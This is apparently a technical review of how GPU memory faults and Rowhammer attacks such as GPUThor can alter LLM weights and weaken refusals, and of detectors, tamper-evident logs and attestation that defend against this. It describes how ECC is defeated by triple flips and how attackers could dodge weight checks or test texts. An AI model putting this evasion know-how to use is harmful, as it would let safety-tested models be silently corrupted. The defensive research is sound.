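| Bits flipped | Groups with an odd count | Response of the hardware | Data after the check (correct: 1011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | P, R, T | flips *b* back, counts a corrected error | 1011 |
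| *a*, *b* | Q, R | reports an uncorrectable error | 0111, marked as wrong |
| *a*, *b*, *p* | P, Q, R, T | flips *d*, counts a corrected error | 0110 |

In the last row, the attempted repair adds a fourth wrong bit. Every group now has an even count, so a second check of the same block would pass. The log shows one corrected error, as it would after a harmless flip.

In this toy code, which doubles the memory required, every set of three flips leads to a false repair. Wider codes do somewhat better and need much less extra storage. A common layout has 8 check bits for 64 data bits. An odd number of flips can then produce 128 patterns of failed checks, and 72 of them match a single flipped bit, so roughly 56% of triple flips would lead to a false repair. The hardware would report the rest.

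NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its graphics cards use. In *GPUThor*, a study of deliberate bit flips in GPU memory, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred the code's layout from the errors they caused. They concluded that the cards store two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, with one check byte for each half. A true SECDED code couldn't have this layout, because 16 bytes of data would need at least nine check bits and a byte has only eight. Either the code has a different structure, or some pairs of flips are mistaken for single flips. The researchers' tests found no such pair.

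### Two flips in one weight

Following earlier resilience studies, Rubey and colleagues injected two-bit faults, which working ECC would have repaired or reported. A 16-bit weight fits inside one of NVIDIA's 32-byte blocks. The hardware should repair both flips if they fall under different check bytes and report them if they fall under the same one.

On the cards that Lin and colleagues tested, a reported double error also stops every program on the GPU, which stays unusable until someone resets it. Programs can keep reading the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the shutdown, which is hardly enough time for a large model to write one token. An agent would therefore crash before finishing its task, whereas the agents in the experiment finished theirs with a damaged weight.

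A two-bit fault can go undetected if ECC is off, as it often is on some rented machines. AWS and Google Cloud let customers turn it off. ECC was also off on the three kinds of card that the GPUThor researchers rented from a cloud provider, and they had no permission to turn it on. When on, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow a model down by up to 10% on one widely used card.

ECC detects changes that happen after a write, so a fault can also go undetected if the weight was already wrong when the machine wrote it to memory. The hardware computes the check bits from whatever data it receives. In the toy code, if a faulty processor writes 0110 when it should write 1011, the hardware stores the correct check bits for 0110, and every later check passes. The same happens with an altered model file, a mistake in converting the weights to another number format, or an intruder who has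 permission to write to the memory.

Two flips in one weight are therefore an odd model of memory faults. On a card without ECC, single flips should be much more common. In the GPUThor tests without ECC, about 485 blocks had one flip for every block that had two. On a card with ECC, the hardware detects double flips. A double flip best represents a weight that was damaged before it reached the memory, for instance by a faulty processor. Rubey and colleagues' finding that one damaged weight can make an agent easier to hijack holds regardless of the cause. But nobody can use the rate of double errors in memory to estimate how often such damage occurs.

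### GPU Rowhammer as a test of ECC

Rowhammer attacks show how well ECC works against someone trying to defeat it. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. It assumed that ECC was off. The attack produced eight bit flips, each in a different row, across four banks (independently operated sections of a memory chip).

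A single flip, in the top exponent bit of one FP16 weight, cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. SECDED would have repaired all eight flips, since no two were in the same block. NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025).

Several attacks in 2026 produced more flips without getting past ECC. One of them, GeForge, caused 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, according to Tom's Hardware. GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, increased the numbers enormously. With ECC off, the researchers tested four banks on each of four cards, for 24 hours per bank:

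| Card | Bit flips | 16-byte blocks with two flips | 16-byte blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

If ECC had been on and worked on 16-byte blocks, it would have repaired about 99.8% of the damaged blocks and reported another 387 without repairing them. Only two blocks, both on the A5000, had enough flips to escape both repair and reporting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) presents the 387 double errors and two triple errors as results with ECC on, but the paper's counts come from tests with ECC off.

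The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. In four banks of that card, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The uncorrectable errors came about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. Recovery typically takes about 20 minutes, so a machine under constant attack would be out of service for 5.5 hours a day.

The silent corruption matched the last row of the toy table. Three bits flipped in one block, the hardware flipped a fourth, and the program continued. The hardware counted this as a corrected error, although The Next Web writes that such an error leaves no trace. An operator would see the counter rise by one and have no reason to think any data was wrong.

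ECC is therefore a strong barrier against attacks that weaken a model's refusals by flipping bits in its weights. The two triple flips on the A5000 came from about 256 MB of memory. At the same density, roughly 190 of the 1.6 billion blocks in the card's full 24 GB would allow a silent change. The published attacks on refusals needed between 3 and 25 flips in carefully chosen weights. An attacker may be able to influence where the weights sit in memory, but would still need several of these rare blocks to coincide with useful bits. The GPUThor study did not test this.

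An attacker can also change the weights indirectly, which takes only one error that happens to get past ECC. The researchers used multi-bit errors to take over the whole machine while ECC was on. An intruder with that much control can overwrite the weights through ordinary memory writes, which store valid check bits with the new values.

### Which kinds of memory are affected

The GPUThor attack worked on every card the researchers studied closely, all of them NVIDIA Ampere workstation models with GDDR6 memory. The researchers saw no bit flips on the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X memory, or on the A30, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM2). Several other GDDR6 cards also showed none, including the A10, the L4 and the L40. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA likewise says that no flips appeared on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested with the same access patterns.

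These results are weaker than those of the successful attacks because the researchers tested 1 GB of memory on each of these other cards, using patterns they had developed for the Ampere workstation cards. The researchers suggest that the other cards' memory may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack could get around, or may not be vulnerable at all.

The distinction matters for large language models because they often run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory. The evidence so far includes no Rowhammer flip on such a card. If someone found a way to cause triple flips there, ECC would have the same weakness, because these GPUs also rely on SECDED-level protection. Some newer memory corrects errors inside the chip. This lowers the error rate, but Lin and colleagues point out that it also makes errors less visible, so operators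 lose some early warning.

In August 2026, NVIDIA revised its advice in a security notice. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, tells its members that NVIDIA advises keeping ECC on but not treating it as a complete defence. NVIDIA also recommends restricting the GPU's access to the host computer's memory, using data-centre products where security matters most, and watching for memory errors, unexpected resets and remapped rows.

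### What the error logs record

On an ordinary server, the memory controller raises a machine-check exception when it detects an uncorrectable error or repeated corrected errors. Linux logs the exception, usually with the type of error and the memory address. NVIDIA GPUs count corrected errors, and the driver logs the byte location of each uncorrectable one. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row of memory with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and a ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank flags the card as defective. This happened to the A6000 within 18 hours.

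A search for usable flips is therefore hard to hide. On the A5000 with ECC off, GPUThor produced up to 3,584 flips an hour. With ECC on, nearly all of these would appear as corrected errors. The researchers estimate that an attacker could find a usable combination of flips in about four days without causing an uncorrectable error, but the single flips found along the way would still add to the count of corrected errors.

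The records have gaps, though. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. At the A5000's rate, the counter could reach that point in about an hour. The GPU also doesn't log which bits it corrected, and it retires rows only after uncorrectable errors, so a three-bit error that it miscorrects doesn't trigger a replacement. An attacker who already knows where to attack might add only one corrected error to the log.

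Activation counters can give an earlier warning, because they record the accesses that cause Rowhammer flips. The DDR5 memory standard includes per-row activation counting, in which the memory counts how often each row is opened. If a row passes a threshold, the memory signals the controller, which pauses normal work and refreshes the rows most at risk. On the four GPUThor cards, flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations, so a counter could in principle raise an alert well before any data changed. The GDDR6 cards in the study did not have this defence, and the researchers recommend it for future GPUs.

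Activation counters can raise an alert when no bit has flipped and can miss flips that do occur. Some legitimate programs also open the same rows very often, and manufacturers don't disclose the thresholds they use. A related attack called Rowpress holds a row open for a long time, and in extreme cases a single activation is enough to flip a bit. Counters would rarely detect this attack, but ECC would still log the resulting errors. Counters also can't detect accidental faults such as particle strikes, because these don't involve an unusual access pattern.

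### HammerWatch and tamper-evident logs

An intruder who controls the operating system can delete entries from its error log. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, HammerWatch, that lets another computer detect such deletions. HammerWatch combines machine-check exceptions with alerts from the activation counters, and protects the record with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores keys and signs data.

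Each time a new event *m* occurs, the TPM updates a value in one of its registers:

new value = *H*(old value followed by *m*)

*H* is the SHA-256 hash function. Each value depends on all the events before it, so the register works like a running fingerprint of the whole log. Software can add to the fingerprint but can't set it back without a reboot. If an intruder deletes the second of three entries, the remaining two no longer produce the value in the register.

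To check the machine, the outside computer, called the verifier, sends it a new random number each time, which prevents an intruder from reusing an old, clean report. The TPM signs this number together with the register's value, and the machine returns the signature and an encrypted copy of the log. The verifier recalculates the fingerprint from the log and compares it with the signed register value. It also treats a reply that takes longer than ten seconds as evidence of a problem.

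An intruder might still invent a harmless log, calculate its fingerprint elsewhere and ask the TPM to sign that fingerprint. To prevent this, the verifier issues a secret after each reboot. The machine adds the secret to the register before anything else, then deletes its own copy. An intruder who arrives later doesn't know the secret, so they can't calculate a valid fingerprint for a false log.

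The design depends on errors being recorded before an attacker can interfere with the log. An attacker who uses Rowhammer to gain control has to disturb the memory first, so the evidence should already be in the register by then. GPUThor weakens this argument somewhat. The researchers could complete their takeover less than a millisecond after one kind of reported error, and HammerWatch collects errors from an ordinary software log, so the final error might not reach the TPM in time. Errors from the days of searching beforehand would probably still be recorded, unless the machine had rebooted since.

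Herrmann and colleagues tested the prototype on simulated patterns of memory access, 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious. A machine passed only if it had fewer than three memory errors and fewer than three activation alerts. The verifier classified every pattern correctly, so its true error rate on similar patterns of either kind is probably below 0.03%.

The test doesn't show how closely real activity would match these patterns, because the researchers generated them themselves. They simulated the activation counters because current hardware doesn't expose these alerts to software, and they injected the memory errors with a testing tool, without disturbing any memory cells. The test is good evidence that the logging, signing and checking work together, but much weaker evidence that a threshold of three separates attacks from normal use. A single weak memory cell could produce three corrected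 errors on a busy server without any attack, and overheating or a faulty connection can also raise machine-check exceptions. Herrmann and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as an open problem.

HammerWatch also assumes that the TPM is intact and that the attacker has no physical access to the machine. A reboot clears the register, so the operator needs another way to find malicious software that survives a reboot. The prototype covers a server's main memory, but a model's weights usually sit in the GPU's own memory. Covering that memory would require feeding the GPU's error counts into the same kind of protected log. HammerWatch would also miss an intruder who enters with a stolen password, because that causes no memory errors.

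### Codes that detect any change

ECC fails on triple flips because its check bits follow a simple public pattern, and certain combinations of errors fit that pattern. SafeGuard, which Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds an authentication code to each line of memory, the small block that a processor fetches at once. The memory controller calculates the code from the data and a secret key. When it reads the line, it recalculates the code and compares the two codes.

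The number of flipped bits no longer has much effect on detection. An arbitrary change to the line has about a 1 in 2^*n* chance of passing an *n*-bit code, or about one in four billion for 32 bits. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't choose flips that improve those odds. Lin and colleagues list this kind of integrity protection among the defences that would detect their attack. Herrmann and colleagues object that stronger integrity schemes take up storage and slow the machine down.

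Authentication codes would close the gap that GPUThor exploited, but like ECC, they cannot detect data that was already wrong when it was written. The controller calculates a valid code for whatever data it writes, so a wrong result from a faulty processor, or deliberately altered weights that someone has loaded, would pass every later check.

### From disturbed memory to safety behaviour

An ECC log mostly records faults that did no lasting harm to the model. A genuine correction restores the data, so the model's safety behaviour is unchanged. After an uncorrectable error on one of the cards tested, the GPU stops almost at once, so the model cannot keep answering with corrupted data. Safety can suffer only when wrong data stays in use, and in those cases the log either wrongly lists the error as corrected or has no entry for it.

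The counts can still help estimate how often that happens. In the GPUThor test with ECC on, there was one silent corruption for 94 reported uncorrectable errors. At about one reported error an hour, a card under constant attack would have a silent corruption roughly every four days. This rate is very rough because it is based on a single event, and it applies to one attack on one card.

Accidental errors follow different patterns. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, an NVIDIA research paper, used neutron beams to cause errors in GPU memory and found that the wrong bits in a multi-bit error tend to be close together. It proposes codes that exploit this pattern, the best of which reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. A fleet with such codes could have as many disturbances as one without them but far fewer wrong weights,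 so their raw error counts would not be comparable.

Confirming a silent corruption does not show how it affects safety, because the damaged block might hold eight 16-bit weights, part of a conversation's cache, or data that the model never uses.

A burst of corrected errors, an unexplained reset or a newly retired memory row is a good reason to reload the weights from a clean copy and repeat the safety tests on that machine. A log without these events is a much weaker reason to skip the tests, because error-correcting memory doesn't detect a weight that was already wrong when the machine wrote it to memory.

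## Checking weights and arithmetic while the model runs

An operator can detect wrong weights by hashing them again while the GPU is using them and comparing the result with the hash of a clean copy. The hashes will differ if a faulty processor wrote a weight incorrectly, an intruder changed one, or three bit flips got past the ECC. Arithmetic results have no stored reference to compare against, so they need other checks.

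### Hashing the weights

A matching hash shows that the hashing program read the same bytes as are in the clean copy. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same hash.

The operator has to compute the reference hash from the weights as the GPU stores them. Serving software often converts a model to another number format or splits it among several GPUs, so the operator should take a separate hash for each GPU after a clean load. Confirming that this first load was clean requires load-time measurement.

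Some systems use an XOR sum, a fingerprint that takes less computation. Each bit records whether the number of 1s in that position across all the values is odd or even. A single flip always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position of different weights cancel out. XOR sums are therefore good at detecting accidental faults but poor at detecting tampering, since an attacker can choose flips that cancel.

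Hashing a model's weights requires reading all of them, which means reading 16 GB for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. A GPU that reads its memory at 2 TB a second needs 8 milliseconds for this, about as long as it takes to read the weights when producing one token. If the server's CPU does the hashing instead, copying the weights there at 25 GB a second takes about 0.6 seconds, and one core that hashes 1.5 GB a second needs 11 seconds. A check every ten minutes would occupy that core for less than 2% of the time. These speeds are round numbers rather than measurements, but checking several times an hour seems practical.

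*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) argues that comparing every weight with a clean copy is often impractical, because storage and networks are too slow to move a large model. This is a fair objection to fetching the clean weights, but a stored hash avoids the problem because it takes only 32 bytes for each block of weights.

The main weakness is the time between checks. With a check every ten minutes, a bit flipped at a random moment stays in use for five minutes on average, during which a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second would generate 300,000 tokens. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) argues that long intervals can still be safe because Rowhammer attacks are slow, citing an experiment that took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. That argument is weaker now, because GPUThor produced thousands of flips an hour on one card with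 ECC off, and an attacker who has already found the weak cells needs much less time to use them. An intruder who can write to memory could also restore the original weights just before a scheduled check, so checks at random times are safer.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Suppose the GPU computes *C* = *A*·*B*, where *A* holds values from the previous step and *B* holds weights. Let *e* be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by *e* adds up each of its rows, so *C*·*e* lists the row sums of the result. Matrix multiplication gives the same answer however the factors are grouped, so

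*C*·*e* = (*A*·*B*)·*e* = *A*·(*B*·*e*).

The right-hand side doesn't use *C*, so it can serve as an independent check. The check also takes little computation, since multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, while the check takes *n*² and some additions.

If *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is one row, then the product *AB* is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its row sums are (41, 93). The row sums of *B* are (11, 15). Multiplying *A* by these gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93, so the two results agree.

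If the arithmetic unit returns 54 instead of 50, the row sums of the result become (41, 97). The mismatch shows that the second row is wrong. A similar check on the columns would identify the second column, and the size of the mismatch would give the correction.

Now suppose the arithmetic works but a memory fault has changed the 8 in *B* to 0. The product becomes [[19, 6], [43, 18]], with row sums (25, 61). If the operator stored the row sums of *B* when loading the model, the check still computes (41, 93) and raises an alarm. If the GPU recomputes them from the corrupted *B*, it gets (11, 7), and the check computes 11 + 14 = 25 and 33 + 28 = 61. These match the product's row sums because the GPU multiplied the corrupted matrix correctly, so the check passes.

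Stored sums also require much less computation than summing *B* again when the model writes a reply for one user. *A* then has a single row, so the product takes only *n*² multiplications. Summing *B* again would add about *n*² additions, while using the stored sums adds only *n* multiplications.

Even a stored checksum misses some errors. If the 7 and the 8 in *B* change places, the row still adds up to 15, and the check passes although every entry of the product is wrong. Random faults rarely cancel out like this, but an attacker who knew the method could look for changes that do. Replacing the vector of ones with a secret vector of random numbers would make this much harder.

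### Rounding and the threshold

The example uses whole numbers, so the two sides agree exactly. On a GPU, rounding usually makes them differ, so the checker has to ignore differences below some threshold.

In a row of 4,096 bfloat16 results between 1 and 2, rounding can move each result by up to 1/256, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in that range are 1/128 apart. If all the rounding errors pointed the same way, the row sum could be off by as much as 16. They usually point in random directions, so the sum is typically off by about 0.14. A threshold of 16 would never give a false alarm, but it would miss a fault that changed one result from 1.5 to 15. A threshold of 0.7 would catch that fault but still miss a change from 1.5 to 2.

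Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found a way to reduce this noise in AEGIS, a detector that ByteDance uses while training language models. GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit precision, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS takes its checksum from the 32-bit totals. In a test on a healthy machine, the researchers flipped single bits in an input. The effect of the flips was clear in checksums taken from the 32-bit totals, but was hidden by rounding errors in checksums taken from the rounded results.

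AEGIS also adjusts its threshold as it runs. It raises the threshold after a suspicious difference, for instance by doubling it, and lowers it again after a period without one. When a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS repeats the suspicious part of the calculation during idle time and compares the results bit for bit. It reports a fault only if they differ, so rounding alone can't cause an alarm. But if the same GPU repeated the calculation and made the same mistake, the results would match and AEGIS would not report a real error.

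### Three detectors for running models

LM-Fix runs the model on a fixed piece of text, records its internal values just before it chooses the next token, and compares them with a stored record. Healthy hardware repeats the calculation exactly, so any difference counts as a fault. The test can run after the model writes each reply but before the user receives it, which shortens the time a corrupted weight can affect answers.

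Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. Detection of the flips rose with the length of the test text, probably because more tokens give a small change more chances to survive rounding.

| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
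| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The paper's abstract claims a detection rate above 94%, but five of the ten models fell short of that at 200 tokens, the recommended length. When several bits were flipped at once, detection approached 100%. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of the weights and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate. An exact comparison should give no false alarms if the test always runs in the same way, but the researchers also suggest running it in the same batch as users' requests. Batch size can change rounding, so this could cause false alarms on many servers. Karamat and colleagues also warn that a single fixed text may not exercise every part of the model, and that an attacker could exploit this. The risk seems greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their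 weights.

Tahmasivand and colleagues say that LM-Fix also covers arithmetic faults, but this is true only of faults still present when the test runs. A one-off error while the model is generating a user's reply would be over by then.

SAVE, by Zheng and colleagues, compares the weights directly with a clean copy. After the GPU has used a layer's weights, SAVE copies them back to the main processor, which checks them while the GPU works on the next layer. SAVE keeps the most sensitive intermediate results in a few megabytes of memory assumed to be free of faults, checks others against the range that a layer can produce, and recalculates some at lower precision.

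In simulations with up to about 4,000 flipped bits, models protected by SAVE kept their accuracy. The system added less than 9% to running time on average, or 10–15% for a model in 16-bit or 8-bit format. It also added 20% more work for the main processor and needed enough memory for a second copy of the weights. There is no separate figure for false alarms, but in a scan of every weight bit in one image model, SAVE classed about 11% of the bits as needing protection although flipping them did no harm. It classed no harmful bit as safe.

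These tests covered image recognition, robotics and decision-making, not large language models, where SAVE would be harder to apply. With the speeds assumed above, copying 16 GB of weights back takes about 80 times as long as reading them to produce a token, so checking after every token would make a single conversation extremely slow. The researchers also leave protection of the key-value cache to future work. They suggest that chat systems can tolerate occasional errors because users easily notice irrelevant answers. That may be true of gibberish, but dangerous instructions would not seem irrelevant to a user who asked for them.

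BitFlipScope is designed to find where a model is damaged. When a clean copy is available, it runs both models on the same questions and compares their internal values block by block. A sudden divergence marks the damaged block. BitFlipScope then narrows the search to one part of the block, hashes the weights there and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. In one example, this reduced the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million.

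BitFlipScope found the damage at every location tested in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers chose flips that did severe damage. One cut the 3-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge benchmark from 61% to 3.2%, a drop any user would have noticed. These results don't show whether BitFlipScope would find a flip that leaves most answers intact. The alarm threshold is also set so that about one in 1,000 clean comparisons exceeds it, and the paper gives no overall false-alarm rate for this mode.

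When there is no clean copy of the model to compare against, BitFlipScope slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures how much the model's errors change. The change is unusually large for a damaged block. This mode gave no false alarms on a clean model, though the paper doesn't report the number of runs. It needs at least two extra passes per block over a set of test questions, so it suits an investigation better than continuous monitoring.

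BitFlipScope can then switch off the damaged block, which brought the smaller model's benchmark score back to 51%. This repair might restore general ability but weaken refusals if the block is important for producing them. In the model that Zong and colleagues studied, layers 8 to 11 did more than other layers to produce refusals. Karamat and colleagues didn't test whether the repair weakened refusals.

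### How often GPUs compute wrongly

Most of the evidence on arithmetic faults comes from training, where thousands of GPUs work on one calculation for weeks. During 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. After the company introduced AEGIS, other methods found only one more incident in its training jobs.

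Figures from Meta give a similar rate. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs. Silent corruption caused 1.4% of these failures, which also works out to one incident every eight days, or one per 3.2 million GPU-hours.

ZenML, a software vendor, attributes to Meta a rough estimate of one silent fault per thousand devices, which is reasonably close to the ByteDance numbers. If all 35 million hours came from the same 10,000 GPUs, each GPU would have run for about five months, and 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand.

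The faults that AEGIS found were permanent defects that only occasionally caused errors. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one bad GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10^20. The GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead. The errors also appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, so a GPU can pass a standard test and still fail on real work.

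Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, and found the same dependence on the task. When they repeated the work that had exposed a defect, some GPUs failed every time and others failed once in 100 million attempts. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that NVIDIA's own diagnostic suite catches about 70% but takes hours per GPU. Testing new hardware isn't enough, because only a quarter of the defects appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year later.

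Memory error counts on these GPUs had no relation to the arithmetic errors, and clock speeds, temperatures and status registers looked the same as on healthy machines. The researchers conclude that the only way to find such faults is to check the results of the arithmetic.

Hashing results only where GPUs exchange data slowed training by 4.3%, while hashing after every operation slowed it by 683.9%. Heavy monitoring also lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, probably because it changed the timing of their work, so a GPU might make fewer errors when monitored than in ordinary use.

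Checks on matrix multiplication would also have missed the first detected error on many of these GPUs. That error came from an ordinary matrix multiplication on only four of the 23. On others, it came from operations such as attention and normalisation, which rescales values between layers. The four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication all gave correct results in bfloat16 and FP16 on their specialised matrix units, which do most of a language model's computation. This would be reassuring for anyone serving such models if it held more widely, but four GPUs are too few to generalise from.

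### Detecting small errors during training

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the matrix multiplications of models in training. Their detector monitors the size of the gradients, which determine how the weights should change, and the size of each weight update. If an update looks harmful, the system recomputes the training step.

This method works best when the damage is large. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of it on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The trained model's perplexity ended up 1.25 points too high when they corrupted 100,000 values at a time, but 2.49 points too high when they corrupted only ten, because the detector missed more of the damage. The same pattern appeared in a smaller Qwen model. These results come from a rival team's version, so they may understate how well the method works.

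TrainSDC, the detector that Xia and colleagues propose, calculates the inputs to attention twice and compares the results. Elsewhere, it measures how much each layer amplifies its input and looks for a GPU that differs from the others. The researchers corrupted 10, 1,000 or 100,000 values at a time, flipping four random bits in each. These are the detection rates for faults in the forward pass, the part of training that resembles normal use:

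| Values corrupted at once | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 78.4% |
| All tests | 71.2% | 62.9% |

TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean training steps and slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen. The double calculation caught every fault in the part it covered, so all the misses came from parts that relied on a threshold.

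The threshold made a large difference. In a smaller test on Llama, the most sensitive setting caught all 48 ten-value faults but gave false alarms on 33 of 200 clean steps. Raising the threshold by half reduced the false alarms to three, but also reduced the faults caught to 17. Even a low false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. If a server ran one check a second, one false alarm in 1,628 checks would mean one about every 27 minutes.

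Models trained with TrainSDC finished almost as well as models trained without faults, even though it missed a third of the faults. Most of the benefit came from a separate measure that rescales gradients so that bit flips usually shrink them. With ten corrupted values, that measure alone cut the rise in Llama's perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07, while the double calculation alone cut it to 4.00.

### What carries over to inference

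Results from training are a poor guide to how much harm an arithmetic fault does during inference, when a finished model answers users, because a fault during training can enter the weights. The damage in training also correlates strongly with how stable the training is, according to *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an article based on tests with faulty hardware.

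The figures on defective GPUs should carry over better from training to inference, since companies often use the same kinds of chip for both. But the faults depend on the operation, number format and values involved, so a GPU that fails in training may work correctly in inference, or the other way round.

Matrix checksums suit inference better than training because the weights stay fixed. An operator can calculate the row sums of every weight matrix once and keep them in protected memory, whereas in training they would be out of date after each update. The same checksum can detect both arithmetic errors and most changes to the weights.

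Other methods designed for training are less suited to inference. Altenbernd and colleagues' signals come from gradients and weight updates, which inference doesn't have. AEGIS limits the extra work by using calculations that training software already performs twice to save memory, but an inference server would have to repeat them just for the check. TrainSDC's double calculation would also take up a larger share of the running time, because the forward pass is only about a third of the work in training. Its comparison between GPUs relies on several machines running the same weights in step, while inference servers handle different requests at different times. An operator could instead re-run a sample of requests on another machine to check the outputs.

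Recovery also differs between training and inference. A training job can go back to an earlier saved copy and repeat the lost work. During inference, the server has often sent the reply, or an agent has acted on it, before a slower check finishes.

### Tests on faults that affect safety

Almost all of these experiments measure harm by accuracy, perplexity or training loss:

| Detector | Faults in the test | Measure of harm |
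|---|---|---|
| LM-Fix | random flips in weights, and flips from two attacks on refusals | perplexity, for missed random flips only |
| SAVE | simulated flips in GPU memory | accuracy, or validity of a robot's actions |
| BitFlipScope | single flips chosen to cause severe damage | accuracy on general knowledge questions |
| AEGIS | real hardware faults during training | mismatched results and training loss |
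| Altenbernd and colleagues | injected arithmetic faults during training | gradients and training loss |
| TrainSDC | injected arithmetic faults during training | training loss and perplexity |

Only the LM-Fix study used bit flips from attacks designed to remove refusals. LM-Fix detected 100% of them in Llama-3.2-3B in FP8 format, with 5, 10, 20 or 25 flips at a time. The paper doesn't report the number of altered copies tested or their refusal rates.

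Testing the model in FP8 makes this result less informative. One of the two attacks came from Zahran and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the LM-Fix team. In their own experiments, 25 flips did not weaken this model in FP8, so LM-Fix may have detected flips that hadn't reduced safety at all. The FP16 version would have been a better test because it lost most of its refusals after the same number of flips.

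LM-Fix, which runs a test text through the model and checks whether the result has changed, would probably detect an attack that flips three bits. With a 200-token test, it missed 4.9% of random single-bit flips in the FP16 version of the model. If it missed flips independently, it would miss all three about once in 8,500 attacks. Attacks on refusals usually make large changes to weights, which are easier to detect than random ones. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the test text and searches for flips that leave its result unchanged, and nobody has published a test of LM-Fix against such an attacker.

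A hash detects any change to the weights and takes little compute, so an operator doesn't need to know which changes affect safety. Arithmetic is harder to check, because most low-overhead checks have to tolerate small errors to allow for rounding. TrainSDC missed more than half of the faults that corrupted ten values, and one of the defective GPUs at ByteDance typically produced errors smaller than 0.001. No published experiment has measured whether errors of that size change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

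## Attestation: tying the running model to the evaluated one

An operator can hash a model's weights and compare the result with a clean copy, but customers and regulators must then trust the operator's report. Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence they can check themselves. A chip signs a statement of what its machine has loaded, and an outside computer, the verifier, compares that statement with what should be loaded. If the statement covers the weights and the software, the verifier can tell whether the machine loaded the model that was safety-tested.

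The statement usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The computer's owner should not be able to read or alter anything inside this region, even with full control of the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, and cloud companies rent out these virtual machines as "confidential computing".

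### How a machine proves what it has loaded

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a secret key that software can't read, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the code and settings it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together and returns them as a report.
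5. The verifier checks that the signing key traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the measurement equals a known-good value.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, express the report as

report = Sign(*H*(code), random number)

where *H* is a hash function and only the chip holds the signing key. The random number rules out old reports, and altered code fails the check because its hash is different.

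Verifiers also need a trustworthy known-good value. If the software is open source and compiles to identical bytes every time, they can build it and calculate the hash themselves. If the software is secret, they have to accept a value from the developer. As Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*, they then know only that something with that hash is running. The guarantee also depends on the verifier's own software being correct, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes.

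Someone has to run the safety tests on a model and link the score to the hash of its weights. Publishing the weights would not replace this step, because nobody can determine a model's refusal rate by reading billions of numbers.

### What a GPU's report covers

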